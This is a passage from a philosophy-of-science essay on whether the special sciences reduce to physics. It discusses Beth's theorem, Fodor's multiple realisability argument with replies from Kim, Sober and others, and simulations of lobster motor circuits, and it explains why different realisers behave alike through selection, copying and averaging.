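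Even when a term has a short definition, the derivations that use it may be long. In the Game of Life, squares on a grid turn on and off according to a few simple rules. A "glider" is a pattern of five squares that reappears one place along the diagonal after every four steps, which anyone can check by hand. But for patterns with thousands of gliders, Butterfield thinks it would be mad to work everything out from the basic rules instead of studying the higher-level behaviour directly.

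### Beth's theorem

Beth's theorem also seems to turn supervenience into reduction. Suppose a theory contains physical terms and the predicate "is money". The predicate is implicitly definable if, whenever two models of the theory (structures in which all its sentences are true) have the same objects and the same physical facts, the same objects are money in both. This is supervenience within the theory. In 1953 the logician Evert Beth proved that in first-order logic, where sentences are finite and "all" and "some" apply to objects but not to properties, any predicate that is implicitly definable in this way also has an explicit, finite definition in physical terms.

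The proof uses a copy of the theory in which "money*" replaces "money" throughout. If the physical facts settle what is money, the theory and its copy together entail that whatever is money is also money*. In first-order logic, some finite part of the two theories is enough to prove this. Craig's interpolation theorem then provides a formula that uses only the vocabulary the two theories share, which is the physical vocabulary. Being money entails satisfying the formula, and satisfying it entails being money*. Replacing "money*" with "money" in the second entailment shows that whatever satisfies the formula is money, so the formula defines "money" in physical terms.

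Dewar and colleagues explain that Beth's theorem does not apply to the lamps, because it requires a set of sentences, in the combined vocabulary of both levels, that is true in exactly the possible combinations of lower-level and higher-level facts. No such set exists for the lamps. Any sentence that is true in every permitted case is also true in the forbidden case where all the lamps are on and F is false, because switching off a lamp that the sentence does not mention turns the forbidden case into a permitted one. The map from lamps to F is therefore discontinuous, since F stays false as more and more lamps come on and becomes true only when all of them are on. *Supervenience, Reduction, and Translation* (2022) studies topological conditions on the map that guarantee reduction for simple languages like the one describing the lamps, and uses other mathematical tools to do the same for first-order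 theories.

Applying Beth's theorem to economics requires a joint theory of physics and economics that is true of all and only the possible combinations of physical and economic facts. Nobody has such a theory, and supervenience alone does not guarantee that one exists. Even if one does, the theorem sets no limit on how long the physical definition of money might be.

The theorem may also fail to apply for a more technical reason. Physics uses arithmetic, and no first-order theory of arithmetic can exclude models with extra, "non-standard" numbers larger than every ordinary number (0, 1, 2 and so on). If we count only models without these extra numbers as scientifically possible, the possibilities are no longer exactly the models of a first-order theory. Supervenience can then hold without definability, even for a term in actual use. For example, the facts about addition and multiplication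 of ordinary numbers settle which sentences of arithmetic are true, but Alfred Tarski proved that no formula of arithmetic defines the set of true sentences, even when sentences are coded as numbers. Richer mathematical languages can define that set, so this failure of definability is also relative to a language.

### Laws without exact definitions

Even if money had no finite physical definition, physics could still be complete and economic facts would still supervene on physical ones. The lack of such a definition would therefore not support metaphysical autonomy.

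Gresham's law could be derived from physics even if neither "bad money" nor "hoarding" had an exact physical definition. Let A be a region that has a physical description and contains every microstate in which bad money has just entered circulation under a fixed exchange rate. Let B be another describable region that contains only microstates in which people hoard gold. If physicists could show that microstates in A evolve into microstates in B, the law would follow. Nagel's definitions are therefore sufficient for deriving laws but not always necessary. Nobody has found suitable regions for economics, and they might be as hard to describe as money itself.

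If economic terms had no finite physical definition, even someone with unlimited time and patience could not translate economics into physics sentence by sentence, replacing every economic explanation with a finite physical one that had the same content. Economic vocabulary would then be more than an abbreviation, and economics would have a kind of explanatory autonomy that did not come from limits on human time and patience. List's argument shows that this is possible, but not that it is true of money. Our evidence is that nobody can write a physical definition of money, which fits equally well with a finite definition that is too long to use.

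## The argument from multiple realisability

Even if someone found a finite physical definition of money, Fodor would still have denied that economics reduces to physics. His 1974 argument depends on whether the definition would pick out a kind that physicists have any use for, not on how long the definition is.

Cooks know that baking soda bubbles when they add something sour. Millikan, in *Historical Kinds and the "Special Sciences"*, explains how this law reduces to chemistry. Baking soda is sodium hydrogen carbonate, a sour taste indicates hydrogen ions, and chemists can derive that the two together give off carbon dioxide, the gas in the bubbles. Each term in the cooks' law matches one chemical kind. Fodor thought that the terms of economics and psychology do not match physical kinds in this way.

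### The premises

Fodor defined kinds by reference to laws. A predicate is a kind predicate of a science if it occurs in that science's own laws, as opposed to bridge principles. He admitted that "kind" is then no clearer than "law", and that he did not know how to break out of this circle. With that definition, the argument runs as follows:

1. The special sciences have laws about kinds whose realisers are physically heterogeneous.
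2. To reduce such a law to physics, one needs bridge laws that match each of its kinds with a physical kind.
3. The only physical match for such a kind is a disjunction of its many realisers, and a heterogeneous disjunction is not a physical kind.
4. The laws of the special sciences therefore do not reduce to physics.

Fodor supported the first premise by observing that economists generalise about exchanges whose physical descriptions have nothing in common, and that this does not affect how well the evidence supports their generalisations. He treated the premise as empirical. Every economic kind could have turned out to match a physical one, but that would have been "an accident on a cosmic scale". He expected the same of psychology, because different nervous systems may achieve the same psychological end by different means, and a machine without neurons might satisfy the same psychological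 predicates as a person.

The second premise comes from the strict model of reduction that Fodor was attacking. In that model, bridge principles have to be laws, and he held that only kind predicates occur in laws.

Fodor supported the third premise with an example. It is a law that sunlight on green plants causes carbohydrate synthesis, and another that friction causes heat. It follows that whenever there is either sunlight on green plants or friction, there is either carbohydrate synthesis or heat. Fodor did not think this true generalisation was itself a law.

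He still accepted what he called token physicalism, the claim that every event the sciences talk about, including those in economics, is a physical event. He thought that many philosophers believed in reduction only because they had confused it with this weaker claim. There can be evidence for token physicalism even if the kinds in one science don't match the kinds in another. For example, neurologists might find that a psychological event goes with one sort of neural event in some people and another sort in others, and also explain why both sorts have the same effects on behaviour.

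### One law with many implementations

Fodor drew a diagram of how he thought a special-science law relates to physics. The law "S₁ situations bring about S₂ situations" is at the top. Below S₁ is a row of physical predicates P₁, P₂, …, Pₙ, one for each way of realising S₁, and below S₂ is a similar row, P₁*, P₂* and so on. An arrow runs from each predicate under S₁ to one under S₂, and each arrow represents a physical law. For Gresham's law, one arrow might begin with worn silver coins entering circulation and another with paper notes.

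The twelve-state cycle fits the diagram exactly. The law at the top is "Even is followed by odd", and the six arrows below it run from 0 to 1, 2 to 3, and so on up to 10 to 11. If we changed the dynamics so that 4 went to 6, the parity law would have an exception, but the rules for the individual states would not.

Fodor counted this as an advantage of his picture. If physical laws and bridge laws both held without exception, any law that reduced to physics in the classical way would have no exceptions either, and Gresham's law plainly has some. In the diagram, an exception arises when some realiser of S₁ has no arrow to any realiser of S₂. Economists could remove the exceptions by recognising as many kinds of money as there are physical forms of it, but they could then make no general statements about money.

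In phase space, each physical predicate corresponds to a region, and the disjunction corresponds to the union of those regions:

R = P₁ ∪ P₂ ∪ … ∪ Pₙ.

R is just the region that economists pick out with the term S₁. Fodor's critics agree with him that R exists and that most of its microstates evolve under physical laws into the region for S₂. They disagree with him about whether physics gives any reason to treat R as one kind. Physics does give such a reason for the microstates of an ideal gas at a given temperature, because they all have the same total kinetic energy, which appears in many physical laws. Nobody knows of a comparable quantity shared by all the microstates in which bad money has just entered circulation.

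### The square peg

Hilary Putnam used multiple realisability to make a different point about explaining single events. *The Multiple Realizability Argument against Reductionism* (Sober 1999) gives the dimensions of his example. A board has a round hole 1 inch across and a square hole 1 inch on each side. A cubical peg with 15/16-inch sides goes through the square hole but not the round one, because the diagonal of its face is about 1.33 inches and its corners catch on the round hole's edge. Putnam thought that these macroscopic facts explain what happens. He said that a calculation from the particles in the peg and the board would be either no explanation or a terrible one, because it would bury the relevant facts among many irrelevant ones. The geometrical explanation is also more general, since it applies to a peg of any rigid material.

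Sober replies that an explanation with too much detail is still an explanation. The peg's green colour plays no causal part in its fitting, but its particles do, even if Putnam is not interested in them. The peg would still have fitted if its particles had been different and its dimensions the same. That is not enough to show that the particles are irrelevant, because a fair test would also have to vary the dimensions while keeping the particles exactly the same, which is impossible.

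The microscopic details can also change the probabilities. Sober's example is smoking, to which we can add some numbers. Suppose that all cigarette smoke contains one of two carcinogens, and that the first gives a smoker a 20% chance of lung cancer and the second a 10% chance. If 60% of smokers inhale the first, the chance for smokers in general is

0.6 × 20% + 0.4 × 10% = 16%.

If manufacturers change their recipes so that only 20% of smokers inhale the first carcinogen, the overall figure falls from 16% to 12%, although neither carcinogen has become safer. The two realisers of smoking fail the condition for lumpability because they give different probabilities for what happens next. Sober doubts that a figure like 16% can belong to a law if laws have to stay the same over time.

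Sober concludes that the choice between a general explanation and a detailed one is a matter of taste. He accepts that unified theories deserve more confidence than disunified ones when both fit the evidence about equally well, but he thinks unification gives no objective reason to prefer one explanation to another once we accept both as true. "Taste" seems too weak a word, because which explanation is better depends on the question, and taste has little to do with it once we have settled on one. Someone who asks why an oak peg and a steel peg both go through the square hole wants to know what the pegs have in common, and two separate lists of particle positions don't answer that. If the question is why the steel peg scratched the board, the answer has to mention the properties of steel.

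Putnam's argument may not depend on multiple realisability. Sober quotes a footnote in which Putnam says that psychological states would not be identical with physical ones even if only ordinary protoplasm could realise them. Meyering, in *Mind Matters*, also starts from a single physical state. The free electrons in a metal ladder make it opaque and let it conduct electricity and heat. If the ladder touches a power line and kills the person holding it, an explanation has to mention electrical conductivity, because a description of the electrons alone does not show which of these properties mattered. In terms of phase space, one microstate belongs to a cell in each of several partitions, and the explanation has to use the right partition. However, conductivity is itself a term of physics, so the ladder does not show that an explanation ever needs a term from outside physics.

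### Jade

Kim (1992), in *Multiple Realization and the Metaphysics of Reduction*, accepted that the realisers of special-science kinds are heterogeneous and argued that this counts against the special sciences. His example was jade, which comprises two minerals with different molecular structures, jadeite and nephrite, although people once took it for a single mineral. Suppose geologists have examined millions of samples of jade and found every one green, and then learn from their records that all the samples were jadeite. They would have excellent evidence that jadeite is green and none about nephrite. Observations of jade therefore do not support predictions about jade in general, which means that "jade" is not projectible.

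Kim added that if disjunctions were always projectible, evidence would be far too easy to obtain. Every green emerald is also a green instance of "emerald or raven". If enough green emeralds established that all emeralds and ravens are green, they would also establish that all ravens are green.

An obvious objection is that any kind can be written as a disjunction. Emeralds, for instance, are African emeralds or non-African emeralds, and nobody thinks this casts doubt on "all emeralds are green". Kim replied that the issue is whether the things joined by "or" are alike in the relevant ways. African emeralds resemble other emeralds in the ways that matter for colour, but we have no such assurance about jadeite and nephrite.

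Suppose that before seeing any samples we give a probability of 0.5 to all jadeite being green and 0.5 to all nephrite being green, and treat the two as independent. The probability that all jade is green is then 0.25. Enough green samples of jadeite would raise this to nearly 0.5, but the probability that all nephrite is green would stay at 0.5. Now suppose instead that we had expected the two minerals to be alike, with a probability of 0.45 that both are always green, 0.45 that neither is, and 0.05 for each of the mixed cases. The same samples would then raise the probability that all nephrite is green from 0.5 to nearly 0.9. So whether observations of one realiser support predictions about another depends on our reasons for expecting the two to behave alike.

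### Pain

The debate has mostly been about the mind, although the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mind and Multiple Realizability* notes that types in chemistry, biology and the social sciences can be multiply realisable too. Kim imagined that one kind of neural state realises pain in humans, another in reptiles, and a third in Martians. Suppose psychologists have established that sharp pains at random intervals make humans anxious. If this is true because of how human brains are wired, it gives us no reason to expect the same of Martians, whose brains are wired differently.

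Kim presented this as a dilemma. Let N be the disjunction of the three neural states. As a matter of law, a creature is in pain exactly when it is in N. If N is too heterogeneous to appear in laws, it is hard to see how pain could, since the two always occur together and pain has its effects through its realisers. But if pain can appear in laws, N should be able to as well, and Fodor loses his reason for refusing to use N in a reduction.

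Fodor replied in 1997 by distinguishing disjunctive kinds from multiply realised ones. To be jade is simply to be jadeite or nephrite, and once we know about the two minerals, a law about jade has nothing further to describe. On his view, pain is a kind with its own laws, and the neural states are only different ways of having it. He also denied that projectibility passes from one predicate to another just because both are true of the same things. Pain could then be projectible even if N is not.

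Fodor already hinted at this in his 1974 paper. Everything that anyone has moved to within three miles of the Eiffel Tower might happen to share some other property that does appear in a law. The law would then be true of all those things, but not because of their distance from the tower.

Sober gives a reason to doubt that this answers Kim. If we know that, as a matter of law, a creature is in pain exactly when it is in N, then on any probabilistic theory of evidence, whatever supports "this creature is in pain" supports "this creature is in N" to the same degree. So pain and N can't differ in how well evidence supports statements about them, at least for someone who knows that they go together. They might still differ in whether they explain the pattern.

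Sober also discusses another argument from the same reply by Fodor. Fodor thought that scientists should prefer the logically strongest claim that fits the evidence, other things being equal. By this rule, they should prefer the claim that anything in N is in pain and that anything in pain becomes anxious to the weaker claim that anything in N becomes anxious. Sober objects that these claims are not rivals, since someone can accept both. He adds that we can make any hypothesis stronger by adding an irrelevant statement, although Fodor believed that a more careful version of the rule would avoid this problem. Even someone who accepts the stronger claim can still hold that physics explains why pain causes anxiety.

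The distinction between jade and pain also assumes that there are laws about pain in general, which Kim questioned. According to a passage that Loewer quotes, Fodor thought that only God gets to decide whether there are. If he meant that no philosophical argument can settle the matter, this is a reasonable answer to Kim, but it also means that Fodor cannot establish such laws by philosophical argument. Pain may turn out to be like jade. Money looks like a better example of a kind with general laws, because we can explain why someone who has observed gold coins and paper notes should expect electronic balances to behave similarly. People hoard whichever money they expect to keep its value, and that expectation does not depend on what the money consists of.

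### Shared causal powers

Kim also argued from causal powers rather than evidence. Scientists, he held, sort things into kinds by their causal powers. Each instance of pain has exactly the causal powers of the physical state that realises it, since otherwise new powers would appear from nowhere. If the human and Martian states have different causal powers, then human pain and Martian pain belong to different kinds, and a single science of pain is impossible. In *Emergence Unscathed*, McClamrock observes that this conclusion would undermine a widespread assumption in cognitive science, and rejects the argument.

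One weak point is the move from "different powers" to "different kinds". A banknote burns easily and a gold coin does not, but either can pay off a debt. Things with very different powers can still share some, and a science can classify them by those alone. If every microstate in the region R evolves into the region for S₂, they all share the power to bring about S₂, however much they differ in other ways. This assumes the law is true, as Kim could object, but the question was whether heterogeneous realisers rule out such a law, and they don't.

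### One reduction for each species

Kim's own proposal was to give up on a single reduction and look for many local ones. A local bridge law applies only to systems with a certain structure. For humans it might be

if x is human, then x is in pain if and only if x is in neural state Nₕ,

and there would be similar laws for reptiles and Martians. Neuroscientists could then derive human psychology from human neurobiology, even though nobody could reduce psychology as a whole. On this view, there is no more a general science of pain than there is a science of jade. There are only separate sciences of human pain, reptilian pain and so on.

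Even a single species may be too varied for local reduction. People's brains differ, and the neural basis of a mental state may change as someone grows up or recovers from an injury. Kim answered that neuroscientists find it worthwhile to look for patterns that hold across a species, which suggests that the differences are not huge. He added that even if they were, each person's psychology would still reduce to that person's neurobiology. This second answer saves local reduction but makes it uninteresting. One can always make a local reduction succeed by restricting it to a small enough region of phase space, but in the extreme case the region contains a single microstate, and the resulting "law" has no generality. The laws of an economics with a separate kind for each physical form of money would have the same problem.

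The philosopher Ned Block asked what the pains of dogs and people have in common that makes them all pains. Kim answered that they share a pattern of causes and effects, and that Fodor's side had never offered more than this. He thought we could describe what remains of pain itself either as the disjunctive property N or as a concept, with shared rules for applying it, to which no single property corresponds. Some critics call the second option eliminativism, but Kim pointed out that nobody concludes that there are no tables just because there are no laws about tables as such.

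Sober disagrees that local reduction is all reductionism ever required. If psychologists explain something by citing pain, rather than human pain, a reduction of human pain does not reduce their explanation. He also thinks biology provides better examples of multiple realisability than psychology, where few well-confirmed models use multiply realisable properties. Models of the evolution of altruism, for instance, use fitness and apply to organisms with very different physiologies.

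### Derivations full of "or"

Local reduction gives Fodor his claim that disjunctions cannot be used to reduce a law. Sober challenges that claim directly with a derivation built from Fodor's own diagram:

1. If Pᵢ then Pᵢ*, for each i from 1 to n.
2. S₁ if and only if P₁ or P₂ or … or Pₙ.
3. S₂ if and only if P₁* or P₂* or … or Pₙ*.
4. Therefore, if S₁ then S₂.

Fodor agrees that such arguments are valid but objects that the disjunctive statements are not laws, so the derivation shows only that the conclusion is true, not that it is a law. Sober replies that if physical laws make the premises necessary, they also make the conclusion necessary, and he sees nothing left to explain about why it is a law.

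Sober also asks what it means for a law to be disjunctive. At normal pressure, water boils if its surroundings are above 100 °C. This law could also be stated as a disjunction that mentions 101 °C, 102 °C and so on, and having a shorter statement doesn't make it any worse as a law. According to Sober, Fodor's answer is that a disjunction may occur in a bridge law only if it also occurs in laws at its own level. "Above 100 °C" presumably passes this test, since water boils by the same process at all these temperatures, while the disjunction of all forms of money does not. Sober accepts the difference but doesn't see why it should keep disjunctions like the one for money out of laws. In 1974, Fodor had warned that anyone who allows disjunctive laws can no longer define a kind as whatever appears in laws, and has to find another definition. Sober compares this argument to Pascal's wager, because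 it gives a reason for wanting there to be no disjunctive laws but no evidence that there are none.

A defender of Fodor might say that the list of realisers is open-ended, so nobody could complete the derivation. If this means only that we don't yet know all the realisers, it doesn't affect whether the derivation is possible in principle. If it means that no complete list exists, premises 2 and 3 are false, but the problem is then the length of the list, not the variety of its items.

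Butterfield considers Sober's refutation definitive, and as an account of what one can derive, it seems to be. But the derivation doesn't show why the realisers all obey the same law. In the twelve-state cycle, one can prove that even is followed by odd by checking all six even states, a proof with the same form as Sober's derivation. One can also prove it by noting that adding 1 to any multiple of 2 gives an odd number. Both proofs rely on just the rule for microstates, but only the general one shows that the agreement of the six cases is not a coincidence. So a reductionist can do better than a long disjunction, provided something about the realisers makes them all behave alike.

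Some philosophers now use multiple realisability to argue that the special sciences describe patterns that physics cannot describe. Sober says that if someone asks what pineapples and prime numbers have in common, it would be a joke to answer that they are all either pineapples or prime numbers. He leaves open whether the argument succeeds, but points out that it concerns what physics has the vocabulary to describe, whereas Fodor and Putnam claimed that there are things physics cannot explain, or cannot explain well.

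### Fodor's definitions turned against him

Other objections accept Fodor's definitions and argue that they lead to problems. One is that physics has multiply realised kinds too. A 2-kilogram body moving at 1 metre per second has a kinetic energy of 1 joule, and so does a half-kilogram body moving at 2 metres per second. If this variety counts as multiple realisation, then a multiply realised property can still be a physical kind. If it does not count, because the laws of energy apply in the same way to both bodies, then by the same standard the difference between wampum and banknotes should not count either, because Gresham's law applies in the same way to both.

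Fodor could answer that the two cases differ in how the realisers are related. A short formula, ½mv², covers every way of having 1 joule of kinetic energy, and physicists use it for purposes unrelated to any special science. As far as anyone knows, no such formula covers the ways of being money. This is a good answer, but it means that the number and variety of the realisers do not support the argument by themselves. The argument depends on whether the realisers share a description that is useful in physics, and for most special-science kinds nobody has shown that they do not.

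A further objection concerns "proper laws", Fodor's term for the laws of a single science. He said that a science's kinds are those that occur in its proper laws, and that the laws of the special sciences have exceptions, unlike those of basic physics. If a proper law must be exceptionless, the special sciences have no proper laws and therefore no kinds, and the first premise is false. If a proper law only has to avoid arbitrary groupings such as "within three miles of the Eiffel Tower", economics can have kinds, but it is doubtful that they are natural kinds, since money exists only because people treat things as money.

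The second half of this dilemma is less damaging. Fodor defines kinds relative to a science, and his definition does not require them to exist independently of people. One can drop the word "natural" and still say that economists need the category of money to state generalisations that support predictions. However, one can no longer use the definition to show that nature itself contains economic kinds in addition to physical ones.

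### What is left of the premises

The claim that special-science kinds have heterogeneous realisers is well supported for money and fitness. Whether it holds for pain and other mental states depends on what neuroscientists find, as Fodor always said. Kim's jade example adds a condition to the claim without refuting it. If the realisers are heterogeneous, we need some reason to expect them to behave alike before we treat observations of one as evidence about another.

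The requirement that bridge principles match kinds with kinds has held up least well. Fodor called it too strong, and said that the point of reduction is to explain the physical mechanisms by which events conform to special-science laws. His own diagram shows how to do this without matching any kinds. The requirement accurately described one ambitious programme for unifying the sciences, and his argument still refutes that programme, but it does not refute the view that reduction requires only a derivation.

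It is true in a modest sense that a heterogeneous disjunction is not a physical kind. Physicists would have no reason to single out the region of phase space that contains all monetary exchanges unless they were interested in economics. But it does not follow that this region cannot appear in a derivation, or that laws about it are anything over and above the laws of physics.

How much of Fodor's conclusion remains therefore depends on what "irreducible" means. On a weaker reading that Loewer describes, the special sciences have their own concepts and ways of gathering evidence, but physics fixes all the laws. Multiple realisability supports this reading well, but it gives no support to metaphysical autonomy, because the laws of physics determine how every microstate in a region evolves, however many dissimilar parts the region has.

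## Why different physical realisers behave alike

Fodor treated the heterogeneity of special-science kinds' realisers as an empirical question, and he expected to find it in economics and psychology. The answer depends partly on how different two realisers must be to count as heterogeneous. No two corkscrews match atom for atom, but it would be odd to say that each is a different way of being a corkscrew.

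### How much multiple realisation there is

Polger and Shapiro, in *The Multiple Realization Book*, set a stricter standard. Things of types A and B are multiple realisers of a kind if they meet four conditions:

1. One science or model puts As and Bs in the same kind.
2. Another puts them in different kinds.
3. The features that separate them in the second classification are among those that group them together in the first.
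4. The difference between them is more than the ordinary variation among members of the kind.

The third condition requires realisers to differ in ways that affect how they do the job. Two corkscrews with handles of different colours fail it, because colour doesn't affect how they pull a cork. Two corkscrews whose handles differ slightly in length pass it but fail the fourth condition. A corkscrew and a pump that forces the cork out with air seem to pass all four conditions as ways of opening a bottle.

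The test is strict because multiple realisation was supposed to refute the view that mental states are brain states, and that view can accommodate small variations. Polger and Shapiro argue in *Multiple Realizability and Evidence* that in many alleged cases the two systems are not psychologically alike, or differ only as individuals do. In *The Autonomy of Psychology and Beyond*, they conclude that natural cases are relatively uncommon. They don't think this threatens psychology, since in their view a science is justified by the causal explanations it gives, whether or not its kinds are multiply realised.

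In one disputed case, experimenters destroyed the pathway that normally carries signals from a ferret's ears, and nerves from the eyes then connected to the auditory cortex. The ferrets could use this part of the brain to see, although they did worse than normal ferrets on some fine discriminations. Woodward (2023), in *Batter(man)ing Fundamentalism*, complains that Polger and Shapiro count both the similarities and the differences against multiple realisation. The rewired cortex develops columns like those of the visual cortex, so the realisers may not be different enough, while the poorer performance suggests that the two groups of ferrets do not share an ability. Woodward replies that whether two things count as the same depends on the effect one wants to explain. For example, water and oil both obey the Navier–Stokes equations, even though one flows more easily than the other.

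Kenneth Aizawa suggested to Polger and Shapiro that growth is a better place to look for multiple realisation. For example, the reflex that keeps images steady on the retina when the head moves has to keep working as a child's head grows. Polger and Shapiro answered that such adjustments do not count as multiple realisation, because nobody had thought they prevent reduction. But whether they count depends on what the concept is used for. Adjustments that do not refute the identity of mind and brain can still raise the question of how different mechanisms produce the same result.

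Bechtel and Mundale (1997), in *Multiple Realizability Revisited*, raise a different doubt. They suggest that one mental state seems to have many brain states because philosophers describe mental states coarsely and brain states finely. Philosophers call both a person and an octopus "hungry", ignoring differences in what they eat and how they look for it, but describe their brains in fine detail. If we describe both hunger and the brain coarsely, the brain states may match too, and if we describe both finely, the two hungers may differ.

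Bechtel and Mundale point out that neuroscientists already describe brains coarsely enough to compare them. In the early twentieth century Korbinian Brodmann divided the human cortex into 47 areas, and he used the same numbering for what he took to be the corresponding areas in other mammals. Brain-imaging researchers often average results over many people. If people's brains performed the same task in very different places, averaging would remove most of the signal.

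Two objections limit what this evidence can establish. First, there is no common unit for comparing the grain of psychological and neural descriptions, and if we say that the grains match only when every neural difference corresponds to a psychological one, we rule out multiple realisation by definition. Second, *Testing Multiple Realizability* argues that similarities due to common descent are the wrong evidence. Humans and macaques inherited much of their brain organisation from a shared ancestor, so the resemblance between them is little evidence of whether a different sort of brain could do the same work. Traits that evolved independently would be a better test.

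Money probably passes Polger and Shapiro's test. Gold's scarcity helps a gold coin hold its value, while a bank balance depends on records and on limits on who can change them. These differences matter to how each works as money, whereas a difference in colour between banknotes does not.

### Twenty million motor circuits

Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) studied a case where the realisers can be counted. In lobsters and crabs, a small group of nerve cells called the stomatogastric ganglion produces the pyloric rhythm, a pattern in which three types of cell fire bursts in a fixed order. Prinz and colleagues asked how precisely the properties of the cells and their connections must be set for the rhythm to appear.

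Their simulated circuit had three cells and seven synapses (connections through which one cell affects another). Four of the synapses could have any of five strengths, and three could have any of six, from no connection at all to one strong enough to control the receiving cell's voltage almost completely. The three cells came in five, five and six versions, with different densities of the channels that let ions through their membranes. Simulating every combination required

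5⁴ × 6³ × (5 × 5 × 6) = 20,250,000 circuits.

Of these, 4,047,375, or 20%, produced bursts in the right order. Prinz and colleagues then applied a stricter test, which required 15 features of the rhythm, such as cycle length and the gaps between bursts, to lie within two standard deviations of their averages in recordings from 99 lobsters. This left 452,516 circuits, or 2.2% of the total.

The successful circuits included all 150 combinations of cells, and six of the seven synapses took every strength tested. The seventh, from the second cell in the firing order to the third, was stronger than 3 nanosiemens (a measure of how easily current flows) in only 0.1% of the successful circuits, although the strengths tested went up to 100. When Prinz and colleagues picked a circuit with a medium-speed rhythm and looked for others within 10% of it on all 15 features, they found a set of 633, in which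 most synapses still varied over the whole range.

The details of a circuit still matter. Almost 98% of the circuits failed the stricter test, and circuits with identical synapses but different cells could behave very differently. A circuit's behaviour depends on the combination of its cells and synapses, because a change in one place can make up for a change in another. The 2.2% pass rate depends on which strengths the researchers chose to test, so it is not the probability that a randomly assembled circuit would work.

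Polger and Shapiro could compare many of these differences to slightly longer handles. But some working circuits lack a synapse that others have, which looks more like a difference in design. A simulation also cannot show that real lobsters vary this much. Nowotny, Szucs and colleagues, in *Models wagging the dog*, question whether a database of models is suitable for finding out how real circuits are built. Prinz and colleagues, however, cite some evidence from animals, in which measured channel densities in the same identified neuron differed severalfold between individuals.

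Later simulations have also found wide variation. In *When can neuronal activity-dependent homeostatic plasticity maintain circuit-level properties?*, seven of 15 network parameters covered more than 94% of their allowed range, even among circuits with similar timing. *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic conductances* reports that the rhythm tolerates changes in the connections between cells better than changes in the cells' own channels. *Mapping circuit dynamics during function and dysfunction* reports that disturbing two apparently identical circuits can reveal differences between them, so they may be alike only under the conditions in which they were first compared.

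### Papineau's challenge

The 452,516 successful circuits all produce the rhythm because Prinz and colleagues discarded the ones that did not. In Fodor's diagram, many different physical laws take the realisers of one kind to the realisers of another, but he describes no such selection and gives no other reason why they should all lead to the same kind. In an interview with Richard Marshall, Papineau says that he, like Kim and Block, has always been puzzled about why such different physical processes always give the same result.

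It would be a large coincidence if unrelated realisers behaved alike. Suppose a kind has ten such realisers, and each is equally likely to lead to any of five outcomes. The probability that all ten lead to the same outcome is 1/5⁹, or about one in two million.

Explaining each of the ten cases separately does not explain why they agree, so a defender of Fodor cannot rule out coincidence by saying that a physical law explains each arrow in the diagram. Similarly, tracing each conception in London would not have explained why boys outnumbered girls in every year Arbuthnot examined. The exceptions to special-science laws do not help either, because we still need a reason to trust the laws in the remaining cases, as Godman (2015) points out in *The Special Science Dilemma and How Culture Solves It*.

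Another reply is that we define many kinds by their effects. If "pain" means whatever makes a creature avoid a source of damage, then all pains have that effect by definition. But the definition does not explain why damage to the body produces such a state in so many different animals. Similarly, economists may have adopted the category of money because its members behaved alike, but that would not explain why new forms of money behave like the old ones.

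Butterfield agrees that this is a real problem for Fodor. An answer must identify something that makes the realisers behave alike without making them physically the same. If they all shared one physical mechanism, their similar behaviour would be no coincidence, but Fodor would have much less multiple realisation to defend.

### Selection

Papineau's own answer is that selection can keep whatever has the required effect. Territorial birds all have some way of discouraging intruders of their own species, but some use songs, some displays and some odours. In each species, birds that kept rivals away tended to leave more offspring, whatever method they used.

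Selection removes the coincidence without requiring all the original variants to have the same effect. If a thousand variants arise, about two hundred of them have the required effect, and selection keeps only those, then the remaining mechanisms all have that effect, however little else they have in common.

*On Multiple Realization and the Special Sciences* (Rosenberg 2001) argues that selection explains why there are different realisers as well as why they behave alike. A process that selects for effects cannot favour one structure over another that has the same effects. Mutations produce many such structures, and as organisms become larger and more complicated, there are more ways to perform the same function.

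Selection can also work within a lifetime. Papineau counts individual learning as a kind of selection, because people keep the behaviour that gets them what they want. Traders who spend gold at the face value of paper money lose by it, and they can learn to stop, whatever the exact wiring of their brains. Prinz and colleagues suggest a related process for the lobsters, in which the nervous system adjusts itself towards a target rhythm. They leave open whether adjustments in single cells and synapses are enough, or whether the animal needs feedback about the whole rhythm, perhaps from its muscles.

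But selection does not make realisers alike in every respect. Rosenberg points out that a solution only has to be good enough for survival and reproduction, so the realisers will be similar in function, not identical. Their side effects are likely to differ, and he thinks the differences will be large enough to obstruct strict laws. Pyloric circuits, for example, can react differently to the same disturbance. A generalisation about their normal rhythm may be reliable, but one about their response to the disturbance has to be restricted to particular circuits.

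Rosenberg adds that evolution often resembles an arms race. When one species evolves a new way to attack, hide or compete, its rivals face a new problem, and their solutions change the problem for the first species. Over long periods, different mechanisms will therefore come to perform any given function. For example, the generalisation that all genes consist of DNA fails for retroviruses, whose genes consist of RNA. Rosenberg also counts prions, proteins that pass on their shape to other proteins, as hereditary molecules that contain no nucleic acid. He expects generalisations that link a function to its physical basis to hold only for a time, perhaps millions of years in biology but much less in the social sciences, where competitors respond to one another quickly.

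The prion example counts against reducing genes to one kind of molecule. It does not by itself rule out laws about what genes do, because new realisers can still have the effect that selection favoured. Rosenberg's point about side effects is a stronger objection to such laws, since it applies to any effect that selection did not control.

Godman objects that selection explains too little, because it gives us a reason to expect all pains to lead to avoidance but no reason to expect them to have anything else in common. Kim's imagined law that sharp pains at random intervals cause anxiety would need a separate explanation. The philosopher Mark Couch makes the same complaint about eyes. All eyes respond to light, but researchers can say little else about eyes in general. Scientists usually want categories that support many generalisations, including some that nobody has thought of yet.

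Copying explains why the different physical realisers of some kinds behave alike. Two copies of the same translation of the Bible match word for word, even if one is ink on paper and the other is magnetised spots on a disk. Drawing on Millikan's idea of historical kinds, Papineau now thinks that copying underlies many generalisations in the special sciences. Godman applies this idea to religions, ideologies and folk wisdom. People who learn a tradition from one another can share many beliefs without having similar brain states. This account fits anthropology well, but it cannot explain why independently developed traditions agree.

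### Averaging

Unlike selection, averaging doesn't require variants or a process that retains some of them, and it works even for things that have no function. Gallow's roulette wheel, used earlier to show how a deterministic process can give stable probabilities, also shows how very different causes can give the same result.

Suppose that a wheel has n red and n black sectors of equal size, in alternating order. Friction slows it in proportion to its speed, so the number of turns it makes is proportional to its starting speed. One croupier's spins all make between 10 and 11 turns. Slow spins are the most common, and the probability density falls in a straight line to zero at 11 turns. If the pointer enters a red sector just after the tenth turn, the chance of red is

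Pr(red) = 1/2 + 1/(4n).

A second croupier favours fast spins to the same degree, which makes the chance 1/2 − 1/(4n). With few sectors the croupiers get very different results, but with many sectors the difference nearly disappears:

| Number of sectors | Chance of red, slow croupier | Chance of red, fast croupier |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75% | 25% |
| 36 | 51.4% | 48.6% |
| 200 | 50.25% | 49.75% |

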